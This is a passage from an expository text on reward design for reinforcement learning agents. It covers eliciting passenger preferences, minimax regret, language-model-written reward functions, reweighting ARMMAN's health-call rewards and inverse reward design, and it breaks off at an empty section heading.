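Fitting weights to a passenger's comparisons works only if the designer has chosen the right features. He could ask her which features matter before he writes the reward, which takes less work than training a car on the wrong one. Research pays little attention to this stage. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents from language models and found that requirements had the smallest share of the work among five stages of development.

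### From objectives to features

The earlier table of driving objectives comes from Shi and Knox's framework. After asking the why-questions and looking for measurable outcomes, the designer drops the redundant outcomes and uses preference queries to fit weights to the rest.

The why-questions separate fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve other objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, note that the same objective can be either, depending on the person. Some people want knowledge for the salary it brings and others for its own sake. The designer therefore can't answer the why-questions for the passenger. If the passenger asks the car to avoid the motorway, the designer may assume that she wants to save time, when she is actually frightened of fast lorries. A reward for quick trips would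 then send her down the motorway whenever traffic was light.

Shi and Knox suggest splitting objectives that have no obvious measure into more concrete parts. If a measure exists but isn't available during training, they suggest measuring one of its causes. For example, a simulator has no passengers to survey about their satisfaction, but it can record jerk.

The outcomes on the resulting list usually overlap. Suppose the designer cares about passenger discomfort and brake wear. Measuring discomfort requires a survey that takes 10 units of effort, and measuring brake wear requires an inspection that takes 3. Hard braking causes both, and counting hard brakings takes 1 unit. Shi and Knox draw such outcomes as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it directly or has covered everything that directly causes it. Counting hard brakings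 therefore covers both outcomes with 1 unit of effort instead of 13. If a hot cabin also causes discomfort, the designer needs a thermometer too in order to cover discomfort without the survey.

In general, a set of measurements is enough if every chain of arrows from a first cause to a wanted outcome passes through at least one of them. Fast algorithms can find the set that takes the least effort to measure, because the problem is the same as finding the easiest way to block a network of pipes so that no water gets through.

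Errors in the diagram carry over to the reward. If the designer forgets that sharp turns cause discomfort, he will drop the survey, and the reward will ignore how hard the car corners. An effect may also not be proportional to the cause that replaces it. Four hard brakings may be far more than four times as unpleasant as one, which a weighted sum can't express without an extra feature. Replacing outcomes with their causes is also in some tension with Knox and colleagues' earlier advice to measure outcomes and leave the method to the agent.

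### How each answer narrows the weights

The three trips from earlier illustrate the last step. Trip A takes 20 minutes with four hard brakings, B takes 25 with one, and C takes 40 with none. As before, w is the number of minutes the passenger would spend to avoid one hard braking. If she prefers B to A, w must be above 5/3, and if she also prefers B to C, it must be below 15.

Each possible pair of weights is a point on a graph with the points lost per minute on the horizontal axis and the points lost per hard braking on the vertical axis. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only the direction from the origin matters, and w is the slope. Each answer corresponds to a straight line through the origin and rules out everything on one side of it. Her two answers leave a wedge between the lines with slopes 5/3 and 15. With more features, the wedge becomes a many-sided cone.

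The next question should cut the remaining range for w roughly in half. The designer can make up the trips, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use imagined ones. He might offer her a choice between a 25-minute trip with one hard braking and a 33-minute trip with none. If she takes the longer trip, w is above 8; otherwise, it is below 8. Ten such halvings would shrink the range for w from over 13 minutes to less than a second.

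For n features, Shi and Knox show that the number of questions grows as

O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε

R is the size of the region that could initially contain the weights, and ε is the error the designer will accept. The O means the formula omits a constant factor, so it describes how the number of questions grows rather than giving an exact count. If that factor were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, then with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, four features would take about 35 questions and eight would take about 77. Halving ε would add only one question per feature.

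This bound assumes that every answer comes from the same fixed weights. Suppose the passenger's true w is 10, but she misreads the question about the 33-minute trip and picks the shorter one. The remaining range is now 5/3 to 8. All later questions concern values inside that range, and she truthfully answers each time that w is higher, so the estimate rises to 8 and stays there. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that answers never contradict each other, and this does save questions, but it also means that nobody will notice the mistake.

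The lowest rate of inconsistency in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues was 6 per cent. Even at that rate, someone who answers 35 questions has about a 90 per cent chance of giving at least one inconsistent answer. A late mistake does little damage because the range is already small, so a designer might sensibly repeat the first few questions.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. Other work suggests that a few well-chosen questions can reveal much about the intended reward. In the *CRED* (2026) user study, people answered six preference queries about a robot's work at a table. The learned rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternative methods. However, the instructions given to participants defined the intended reward, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

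### Stopping before the weights are exact

If A, B and C are the only trips available, the designer can stop after the first two answers, because B is best for every w between 5/3 and 15. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a general method. The regret of a policy is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for the same reward function. The designer keeps the set 𝓡 of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. He then chooses the policy π whose largest possible regret is smallest, a value called the minimax regret:

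MMR(𝓡) = min_π max_{R ∈ 𝓡} [max_{π′} J_R(π′) − J_R(π)]

J_R(π) is the expected return of π under the reward function R, and π′ is the rival policy that would have done best under R. Suppose the designer knows only that w is between 0 and 20. For these trips, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range:

| Trip | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
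| B | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 |

He picks B, and can be sure that no other trip would have scored more than 5 points higher. Another cautious rule, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case return. Here that is C, which always scores −40, while B could score −45. But a passenger who doesn't mind hard braking would then lose 20 minutes on every trip with no benefit.

Now suppose she says she'd spend 2 minutes to avoid a hard braking, but not 15. B's largest regret drops to zero and the designer can stop, even though w could still be almost anything between 2 and 15. In a larger problem, he stops when the minimax regret is low enough to accept. Whether he can stop depends on the options the car has. If a new road offered a 30-minute trip with no hard braking, B's largest regret would rise to 10, and he'd have to ask again.

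With thousands of possible policies, no one can fill in such a table by hand. Regan and Boutilier treat the calculation as a game between two programs. The first picks the best policy against a short list of reward functions. The second searches 𝓡 for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The programs alternate until the second can't find a reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

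Their questions have the form "Is the reward for this action in this situation at least b?", where b is the midpoint of that reward's current range. A person who finds that hard to answer can instead choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. To select the situation, the method multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the agent would be in the corresponding situation, under either the current policy or the rival policy that causes the most regret. If the agent would never be in a situation under either policy, an answer about it can't reduce the regret.

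Regan and Boutilier tried this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method needed fewer than 100 questions to find a provably optimal policy and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. The ranges for the rewards still had about 68 per cent of their original total width. A simpler method, which always asked about the widest range, reduced this to about 16 per cent but took longer to find good policies, because many of its questions were about rewards that made no difference to the choice of policy.

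A second task, sharing computing capacity between two servers, had 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of those rewards. In these experiments, a program that knew the true rewards answered every question without error. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### What is a question worth?

Minimax regret ignores how likely each weight is. If the designer can put rough probabilities on the weights, he can estimate what a question is worth before asking it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the standard formula for this, called the value of information:

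V(q) = E[max_y E(U(y) | answer to q)] − max_y E(U(y))

U(y) measures how good outcome y is for the person. The first term is the expected result of choosing after hearing the answer to question q, averaged over the possible answers. The second term is the expected result of choosing now. A question has zero value if every possible answer would lead to the same choice.

Suppose the designer thinks w is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20. Without asking, he'd choose trip B, with an average return of −33.7. If he asks whether she prefers B or C, he'll give her C when w is 20 and B otherwise, which raises the average to −32.0. If he asks about A and B instead, it rises only to −33.0. The first question is therefore worth about 1.7 minutes per trip and the second about 0.7. If each takes her half a minute to answer, the gain from either one exceeds that time on the first trip.

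Viappiani and Boutilier showed that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best choice question to ask. That holds here. If the designer could offer the passenger only two trips to pick from each morning, the best pair would be B and C, again with an average of −32.0.

Some methods choose the question that would reveal most about the reward's weights. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a robot that has watched a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee. Someone who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may pay little attention to how close it gets to a bystander, and the robot would then learn a misleading weight for that distance. In their method, the robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes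 that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then focuses its questions on the neglected features. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. The corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer.

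The explanations also had a drawback, because a person who looks only at the distance to the bystander gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with spilling coffee. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Missing this information would be a serious problem with a request such as "quickly but safely", where the designer most needs to learn the trade-off between speed and safety.

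### Training a model to ask

The value-of-information formula needs a probability for every answer and a utility for every outcome, which nobody has for an open-ended request. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore trained a language model to ask useful questions without calculating their value. They used requests for images, which raise a similar problem to reward design, since people never describe every detail of the picture they want. The training had four steps:

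1. A language model split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details.
2. For each description, the researchers hid between 1 and 15 of the details, with the important ones more likely to go, and a model wrote a short, natural request from the rest.
3. The model in training asked as many questions as there were hidden details. A simulated user with the full description answered only what it was asked.
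4. The model in training wrote a new description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that it had recovered.

The model made 32 attempts at each request, and training compared each attempt with the group average. Guessing an easy detail therefore gave an attempt little advantage.

On 78 new requests, the model recovered 28 per cent of the hidden details from a patient simulated user before training and 78 per cent after. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after, so the gain came from asking rather than from better guessing. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered less.

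The researchers then ran 456 sessions with 76 people. In each session, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone used the trained model in three sessions and the untrained one in the other three.

| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
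| Minutes taken | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains measure how much cosine similarity to the original increased from the first request to the final result. Cosine similarity compares numerical summaries of two texts or images and has a maximum of 1. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of questions, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for descriptions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024). Training roughly doubled the gains, but they remained small, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't establish that people are more satisfied. The clearest benefit is that people got slightly better results in less time and with fewer questions, though they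 had to read and write more.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a small model directly for the questions it asked about ambiguous requests for hotels, trains and restaurants. Another language model graded each question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The share of tasks completed rose from 26 to 46 per cent, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. However, all the users were simulated, and the reward had no penalty for needless questions. A reward based on whether the model gets the missing details from the user is harder to earn with questions that merely look good.

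Neither study involved writing a reward function. To train a model the same way for reward design, researchers would need a large collection of complete specifications whose details they could hide. Complete accounts of what someone wants from a car are harder to find than detailed descriptions of photographs.

### Limited patience and missing answers

In the image study, people could answer up to 15 questions, but the median was three. By the rough calculation above, Shi and Knox's method could need more than ten times as many for a reward with four features. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, who studied interfaces for asking people about their preferences, also found that people don't want to make extra effort that seems unnecessary. A commuter who will use the car for years may be willing to answer 35 questions, but a taxi passenger won't.

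If people may stop answering at any moment, the most valuable questions should come first. Pranav M R and colleagues tried to teach a second model to do this by training it with simulated users who could lose patience. With such users, it recovered 66 per cent of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69 per cent recovered by the model trained with patient ones.

The person being asked may also not know the answer. Participants in the image study could look at the photograph throughout, and Merker and colleagues told their participants what the robot should achieve. These experiments therefore measure how well questions draw out a goal that a person already has. A passenger who has never ridden in the car has no such reference, and the numbers in the question may shape her answer.

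Regan and Boutilier suggest that if someone replies "I'm not sure", the method can place the reward within a small distance of the value in the question. That is reasonable if she finds the two options about equally good. If she doesn't know, the method treats her reply as the most precise answer she could have given. A designer would do better to leave the range unchanged and let her try both kinds of trip. No answer she gives before training can account for a later change in her goal.

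### Objectives that nobody mentions

Shi and Knox's procedure starts with a complete list of objectives, but people are bad at making one. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then showed them a list of 28 objectives and asked which were relevant. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had listed only 6.0 of those themselves. About 71 per cent had missed at least one of the five they ranked as most important.

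More time didn't solve the problem. In another of their studies, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think and a reminder halfway through. They still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked on a prepared list. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4. A prepared list may tempt people to tick too much, but the students gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective the researchers had added. The students were deciding about their own careers, so a passenger describing a machine she has never used would probably do no better.

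The designer can help the passenger remember more of her objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found in *Improving the generation of decision objectives* that people listed more objectives, of equal quality, when they saw the names of categories. Challenging them to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing also helped. Sample objectives helped less. A designer could therefore show the passenger headings such as money, comfort and other road users, tell her that she has probably left out something important, and ask again.

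Even so, the prompts come from what the designer has thought of. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, address part of this problem with an agent that changes only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. It uses minimax regret to decide which other features to ask about. The box-carrying robot from earlier would then go around the vase or ask to move it, but it can do neither if its model of the room leaves out the vase.

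## Can a language model turn a vague description into the right reward?

A language model has read more about roads, passengers and accidents than any designer could list, so it may fill in details that neither the designer nor the passenger thought to mention. Because it can also write code, a designer can describe the goal in ordinary words, ask the model for a reward function, and have a program test that function by training an agent on it.

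### Write, train, score, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out the loop that many later methods follow:

1. The language model (GPT-4 in their experiments) reads the task description and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the agent can observe and do. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each one.
3. A program gives each trained agent a score F for how well it does the task.
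4. The model receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each term in it changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

One search runs for five rounds and tries 80 reward functions. The record in step 4 is useful because a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. If the record shows that a penalty for hard braking stayed near zero throughout training, for example, the term is doing nothing and the model can raise its weight. When Ma and colleagues left the record out, the average score on one group of robot tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

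On 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, the loop's reward functions beat those written by the tasks' expert designers. Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the experts' reward functions. On every task where they tried this, the resulting reward function was better than both the expert's and the one from an ordinary search, even when the expert's was poor. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. That fits what Booth and colleagues saw on the food-and-water grid.

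### The score decides what the request meant

In these experiments, F came with the benchmark. The loop is another approach to Singh and colleagues' reward design problem, and it relies on F just as their exhaustive search did.

Suppose the designer types "to the office, quickly but safely", and the first round includes reward functions with w = 1 and w = 5, where w is again the number of minutes that one hard braking counts as. The car trained with w = 1 takes trip A, which lasts 20 minutes and has four hard brakings. The car trained with w = 5 takes trip B, which lasts 25 minutes and has one. If F is trip time, the loop keeps w = 1 and builds the next round on it. Even if the model produced the reward function the passenger wanted in the first round, the loop will discard it if F reflects a different interpretation of the request.

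Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people intend, and that many open-ended tasks have no F. They instead had a person watch the agent and type what to change. They used these comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then asked 20 people to compare it with one trained by the ordinary loop. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained on comments, which was a bit slower but had a safer and more stable gait. A search scored on speed would have rejected this slower runner. The method requires somebody to watch and comment in every round.

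A cheaper substitute is a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text and judge frames from a video of the agent. This removes the need for a formula for F, but the model's judgments still depend on the original task description, including any gaps in it.

### Which parts of the loop help?

By 2026 there were many variants of the loop, tested on different tasks with different models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implemented 14 of them in a shared benchmark called BIRD and compared six on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the current best, performed best overall. None of the other five consistently beat the rest.

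The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its own work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most reward during its training, even if a later version did worse
- using task success as the score

Only a designer who can already measure success can use the last of these. Giving the model tips on reward design, or the simulator's source code, had no clear benefit.

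The researchers combined a few simple choices into a method for designers who don't have a score. It ranks its candidates by a vision-language model's judgement, without using the benchmark score during a search, and it outscored every published method except REvolve. The researchers did use benchmark scores on four tasks to decide which choices to combine, but the ranking of methods held up when they excluded those tasks.

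More rounds of revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. The researchers measured this with a distance that ignores potential-based bonuses and is 0 for two reward functions with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the four methods' rewards started at about 0.2 to 0.3, and their average distances rose slightly over five rounds. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. The distance had almost no relation to the agents' scores.

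This isn't a fault in itself, because the best reward for training can differ from the measure of success. But it makes a rising score poor evidence that the model is working out what somebody wanted. The researchers suspect that later rounds mostly adjust the weights and rarely change which features the reward contains.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated each for completion (whether the agent did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both from the research team, but even these two colleagues often disagreed about how a task should look.

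In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The agents flailed their limbs. To find out whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained agents. The benchmark's reward was at fault, so a better search would only have found unnatural movements that scored higher.

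In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One trained robot scored well on the task's reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Any human carer would know to scratch gently without being told. The benchmark had a separate reward for the patient's preferences, on which this robot did badly, but the search didn't use it.

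A person judging a robot from video can't see how much force it applies. The raters' completion ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on the tabletop tasks, where a drawer is visibly open or shut, but at only 0.36 for the assistive robots and 0.26 for the humanoids. A vision-language model has the same difficulty unless someone gives it the force readings. The model in this study also kept scoring videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people watched them and noticed the problem.

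### Wishes about how a task is done

Some easily stated wishes about how an agent should do a job are hard to put in a reward because they depend on which part of the job it is doing. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that carries apples and eggs to a sink. It should alternate between the two and keep away from a stool while fetching or carrying an egg. The state doesn't record what the robot delivered last, so no ordinary reward function can express the alternation. The passenger's voucher for the toll bridge had the same problem.

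Their method has the language model write two reward functions:

- r_high(previous subtask, state, next subtask), which can give points for choosing an egg after an apple
- r_low(state, current subtask, action), which can take points off for going near the stool while the current subtask involves an egg

Training adds these to the existing rewards for finishing the task. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write 24 candidates of each kind for three simulated settings. The table covers only agents that finished the task, and gives the share of them that reached the highest possible total for the task and the wishes combined.

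| Wishes | One ordinary reward | Split reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before the next; avoid hazards while carrying | 12.5% | 69% |
| Alternate apples and eggs; avoid the stool with eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

An ordinary reward could have expressed the chopping order, but only one candidate did, because the code had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion. So the split also makes the reward easier to write. An ordinary reward could have handled the alternation too if the state had included the last delivery. The comparison somewhat favours the split version, because the researchers gave it the list of subtasks and the wishes already sorted into the two levels, while the ordinary version got the wishes in one combined description.

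Thirty people then watched videos from two of the settings and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the written wishes. For the chopping order, agents trained with the split reward averaged 4.47 and those trained with the ordinary one averaged 1.70. For the supplies, the overall ratings were 4.64 and 3.46. These ratings measure how well the agents followed clear instructions, not how well the method finds out what someone wants. With the scratching robot, a person would still have had to think of mentioning force. Qian and colleagues intend their method for wishes that stay fairly stable, because every new set of wishes needs a new reward and new training.

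### A reward without any trial runs

The loop trains dozens of agents, which is impractical when each trial is slow or dangerous. EARS, a system built by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, avoids this by asking about imagined trajectories. First, two copies of a language model play a stakeholder and a facilitator in an interview. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that the available data can't measure, and write a short program for each of the rest, with a guess at its range of values. These programs become the reward features.

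EARS then generates pairs of trajectories within those ranges and picks the pair whose ranking varies most across the sets of weights that fit the earlier answers. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. For each query, a language model compares the two using a written description of the goal, and EARS fits the weights to its answers.

In one pandemic task, rewards built on features from the interview had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.73 with the intended reward (1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers skipped the interview and used the simulator's raw variables as features, the coefficient was −0.42. There were so many raw variables that many queries were about differences irrelevant to the goal.

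Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the simplest approach, which is to ask a language model for a reward function and accept its first answer. They used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, with two known goals for each. Another model turned each goal's formula into two descriptions. The realistic one resembled what a careful person might write, and the very detailed one included exact trade-offs. Four of the six goals show how little pattern there was:

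| Goal | No description | Realistic | Very detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, with a penalty for tightening them too early | −0.08 | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Insulin, mainly to reduce health risk | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, mainly to reduce cost and deaths | −0.20 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Average speed can be described in one sentence, and describing it worked perfectly. But for three of the six goals, the very detailed description did worse than the realistic one. Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences mean little, but a negative coefficient from a careful, page-long description is a bad result.

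### Why more detail didn't reliably help

The two pandemic goals suggest a reason. They have the same formula, except that one adds a penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low. Without the penalty, direct prompting scored 0.68 with the realistic description and 0.58 with the very detailed one. With the penalty, the scores were −0.37 and −0.14. The penalty for each tightening is

10 × (1 − ρ/0.005)²

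where ρ is the share of the population that is infected, critically ill or dead, and it applies only while ρ is below 0.5 per cent. Tightening the rules when nobody is infected therefore costs 10 points, as much as 100 steps under the strictest lockdown. At 0.25 per cent it costs 2.5 points, and at 0.5 per cent it costs nothing.

The very detailed description correctly states how this penalty trades off against critical cases, but it describes the threshold only as an infection rate that is "negligible or very low". A model that takes this to mean 0.05 per cent, or 2 per cent, will rank many runs quite differently from the intended reward. Similarly, the description of the insulin goal in the second row mentions a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose without giving the formula. A long description can be accurate and still omit the most important number. One clarifying question about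 the threshold might have helped more than all the other details.

With the very detailed descriptions, EARS did better than direct prompting on five of the six goals. In the pandemic task with the penalty, it scored 0.32, against −0.14 for direct prompting. With the realistic description, it also did much better on the health-risk insulin goal, scoring 0.85 against 0.27. It did worse on a traffic goal that balanced speed and safe distances. With the realistic description of that goal, EARS scored −0.03 against 0.27, so its reward ranked trajectories in an order almost unrelated to the goal.

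The 0.73 for the pandemic task came from a version that used the true reward to answer the queries. The fall to 0.32 suggests that the language model's answers were a large part of the problem. However, the researchers had fitted the program that gave the true answers to the same trajectories they later used for scoring, which inflates the 0.73.

These tests had no human participants. A language model acting as the stakeholder can list what people tend to care about, which may help with objectives that nobody mentions. But it can't determine how much this particular passenger would give up to avoid hard braking unless she has written it down.

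### Rewriting the reward when priorities change

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers can't phone everyone who might stop listening, so a program chooses whom to call. The program's usual reward is one point for each mother who is still listening, whoever she is. If ARMMAN decides to focus on older mothers, for example, somebody has to change that reward.

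Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, had the language model Gemini Pro write reward functions from a short instruction. The model writes two candidates, and a simulation shows how each would spread benefits across groups defined by age, income, education and so on. Without ever being given a score, the model then picks the candidate whose results best fit the instruction and uses it as the starting point for a second round.

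The researchers tested 16 instructions. Each had a correct reward formula, which they used only to score the results. A score of 0 means doing as well as calling mothers at random, and 1 means doing as well as training on the correct formula. The old reward averaged 0.57, the model's first attempts 0.87, and the rewards it chose after receiving simulated results 0.93. So when somebody states the new priority clearly, a model can recover most of the performance that an outdated reward would lose.

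The simulation drew on records of 7,668 mothers, but ARMMAN did not use the system on real calls. The simulation also tested each instruction separately, with no change in priorities partway through. In practice, someone would have to notice that priorities had changed and write the new instruction.

Letting the model look at results didn't help when the instruction was ambiguous. One instruction was to prioritise mothers who were "technically challenged", by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. An initial reward favoured mothers who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. The revised reward favoured those who used a husband's phone and had enrolled through certain organisations. On average, only 6 per cent of the features in the revised rewards for this instruction were correct. The model was checking the results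 against the same unclear words it had misread.

Even with a clear instruction, revision could move the weights the wrong way. In the correct formula for favouring the oldest mothers, keeping one of them listening is worth 21 times as much as keeping any other mother listening. In one example, the model's first attempt set this ratio at 1.7, and its revision lowered it to 1.2.

### Making the trade-off between groups explicit

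An instruction to favour both older and low-income mothers doesn't specify how to divide the calls between them. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that a version of Behari and colleagues' system made this choice unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward even though another candidate was better for one group and no worse for the other.

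Their own method still uses a language model to write candidates, 20 in all, but takes the final choice away from it. It scores every candidate separately for each part of the request, and then combines the scores by a rule that the user picks. Suppose three candidates raise the two groups' engagement as follows:

| Candidate | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
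| 1 | 30% | 1% | **31** | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 8% | 26 | **144** | 8 |
| 3 | 11% | 10% | 21 | 110 | **10** |

A user who wants the largest total gain would choose the sum, which selects candidate 1, while a user who wants neither group left behind would choose the smaller gain, which selects candidate 3. The product is a compromise between the two. No single rule is the correct reading of the instruction, but the user can see which candidate each one selects before choosing.

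The scores come from simulations or a language model, so they contain errors, but Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors do limited damage. Suppose every measured score lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, where α is at most 1. The winning candidate's true value is then at least α times its measured value. Its measured value is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, which is at least α times that candidate's true value. The user therefore gets at least α² of the best possible value, or 81 per cent if α is 0.9. (For the product rule, value means the square root of the product of the two scores.) The guarantee doesn't help if the model has completely misread one of the groups, because α could then be close to zero.

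Favouring one group can also hurt people the instruction doesn't mention. In one test, an instruction to prioritise low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated ones. Verma and colleagues tried adding a sentence that asked the model in the earlier system to leave other groups as they are. On data that combined mothers' real records with invented effects of a phone call, the average gain for the named groups fell from 6.8 per cent to about zero, while a measure of unintended shifts between other groups fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. When their own method scored those shifts as a separate objective, the gain was 15.4 per cent and the measure of shifts was 0.10.

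The user still has to know which side effects to worry about, and the data have to include the relevant features. But the method keeps the scores of all 20 candidates, so someone who dislikes the result can apply a different rule to them and get another reward function without asking the model to write anything new.

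## Can an agent work out what the designer meant?

Most of the methods described so far produce a reward function that the agent takes literally. An agent could instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and remain unsure about anything that evidence doesn't settle.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a calculation. A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The result is good evidence of how he wants the agent to behave in those situations, but weak evidence about any others. They therefore assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour he really wants in the training environment M:

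P(R_written | R_true, M) ∝ exp(β × J_true(π_written))

Here π_written is the policy that results from optimising the written reward in M, and J_true is its expected return under the true reward. The number β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer writes them at random, and at a very high β the designer nearly always picks one of the best. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent must still divide the right-hand side by its total over all the reward functions the designer could have written.

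Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

P(R_true | R_written, M) ∝ P(R_written | R_true, M) × P(R_true)

The last factor is the probability the agent assigned to that reward beforehand. The total in the first formula takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out the behaviour that every alternative reward function would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either with a sample of alternatives or by treating the behaviour under the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated it.

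### A robot that meets lava

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't cover.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 point. On Alice's test map, the robot can take eight steps on dirt, or five steps of which three are on grass. The reward function she writes sends it along the dirt. The robot considers two possibilities, that Alice gives steps on grass no extra penalty or that she gives each one a penalty of 2 extra points. The dirt route is worth −8 in both cases, while the grass route is worth −5 in the first and −11 in the second. If β = 1 and Alice chooses between two reward functions, one for each route, the probability that she writes the one for dirt is about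 5 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. If the robot initially gave the two possibilities equal probability, it now gives a probability of about 95 per cent to her disliking grass.

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. It behaves identically on a map without lava whether she would give lava −20, 0 or +20 points, so her reward function is equally probable in all three cases. If the robot thought the three values were equally likely before the calculation, it still does afterwards.

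Now the robot can walk four steps to the target, one of them on lava, or ten steps around it:

| Route | Lava is worth −20 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −24 | −4 | 16 | **−4** | −24 |
| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | **−10** |

A robot that is uncertain what its designer meant still walks into the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possible meanings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

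This rule needs a sensible zero point. If the robot scores each route relative to crossing the lava, crossing always scores 0. Going around scores 14, −6 or −26, depending on what lava is worth, so the cautious robot crosses. The robot's typical behaviour in training worked best of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared. They suspect this was because the test maps closely resembled the training maps.

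### Tests with simulated and real designers

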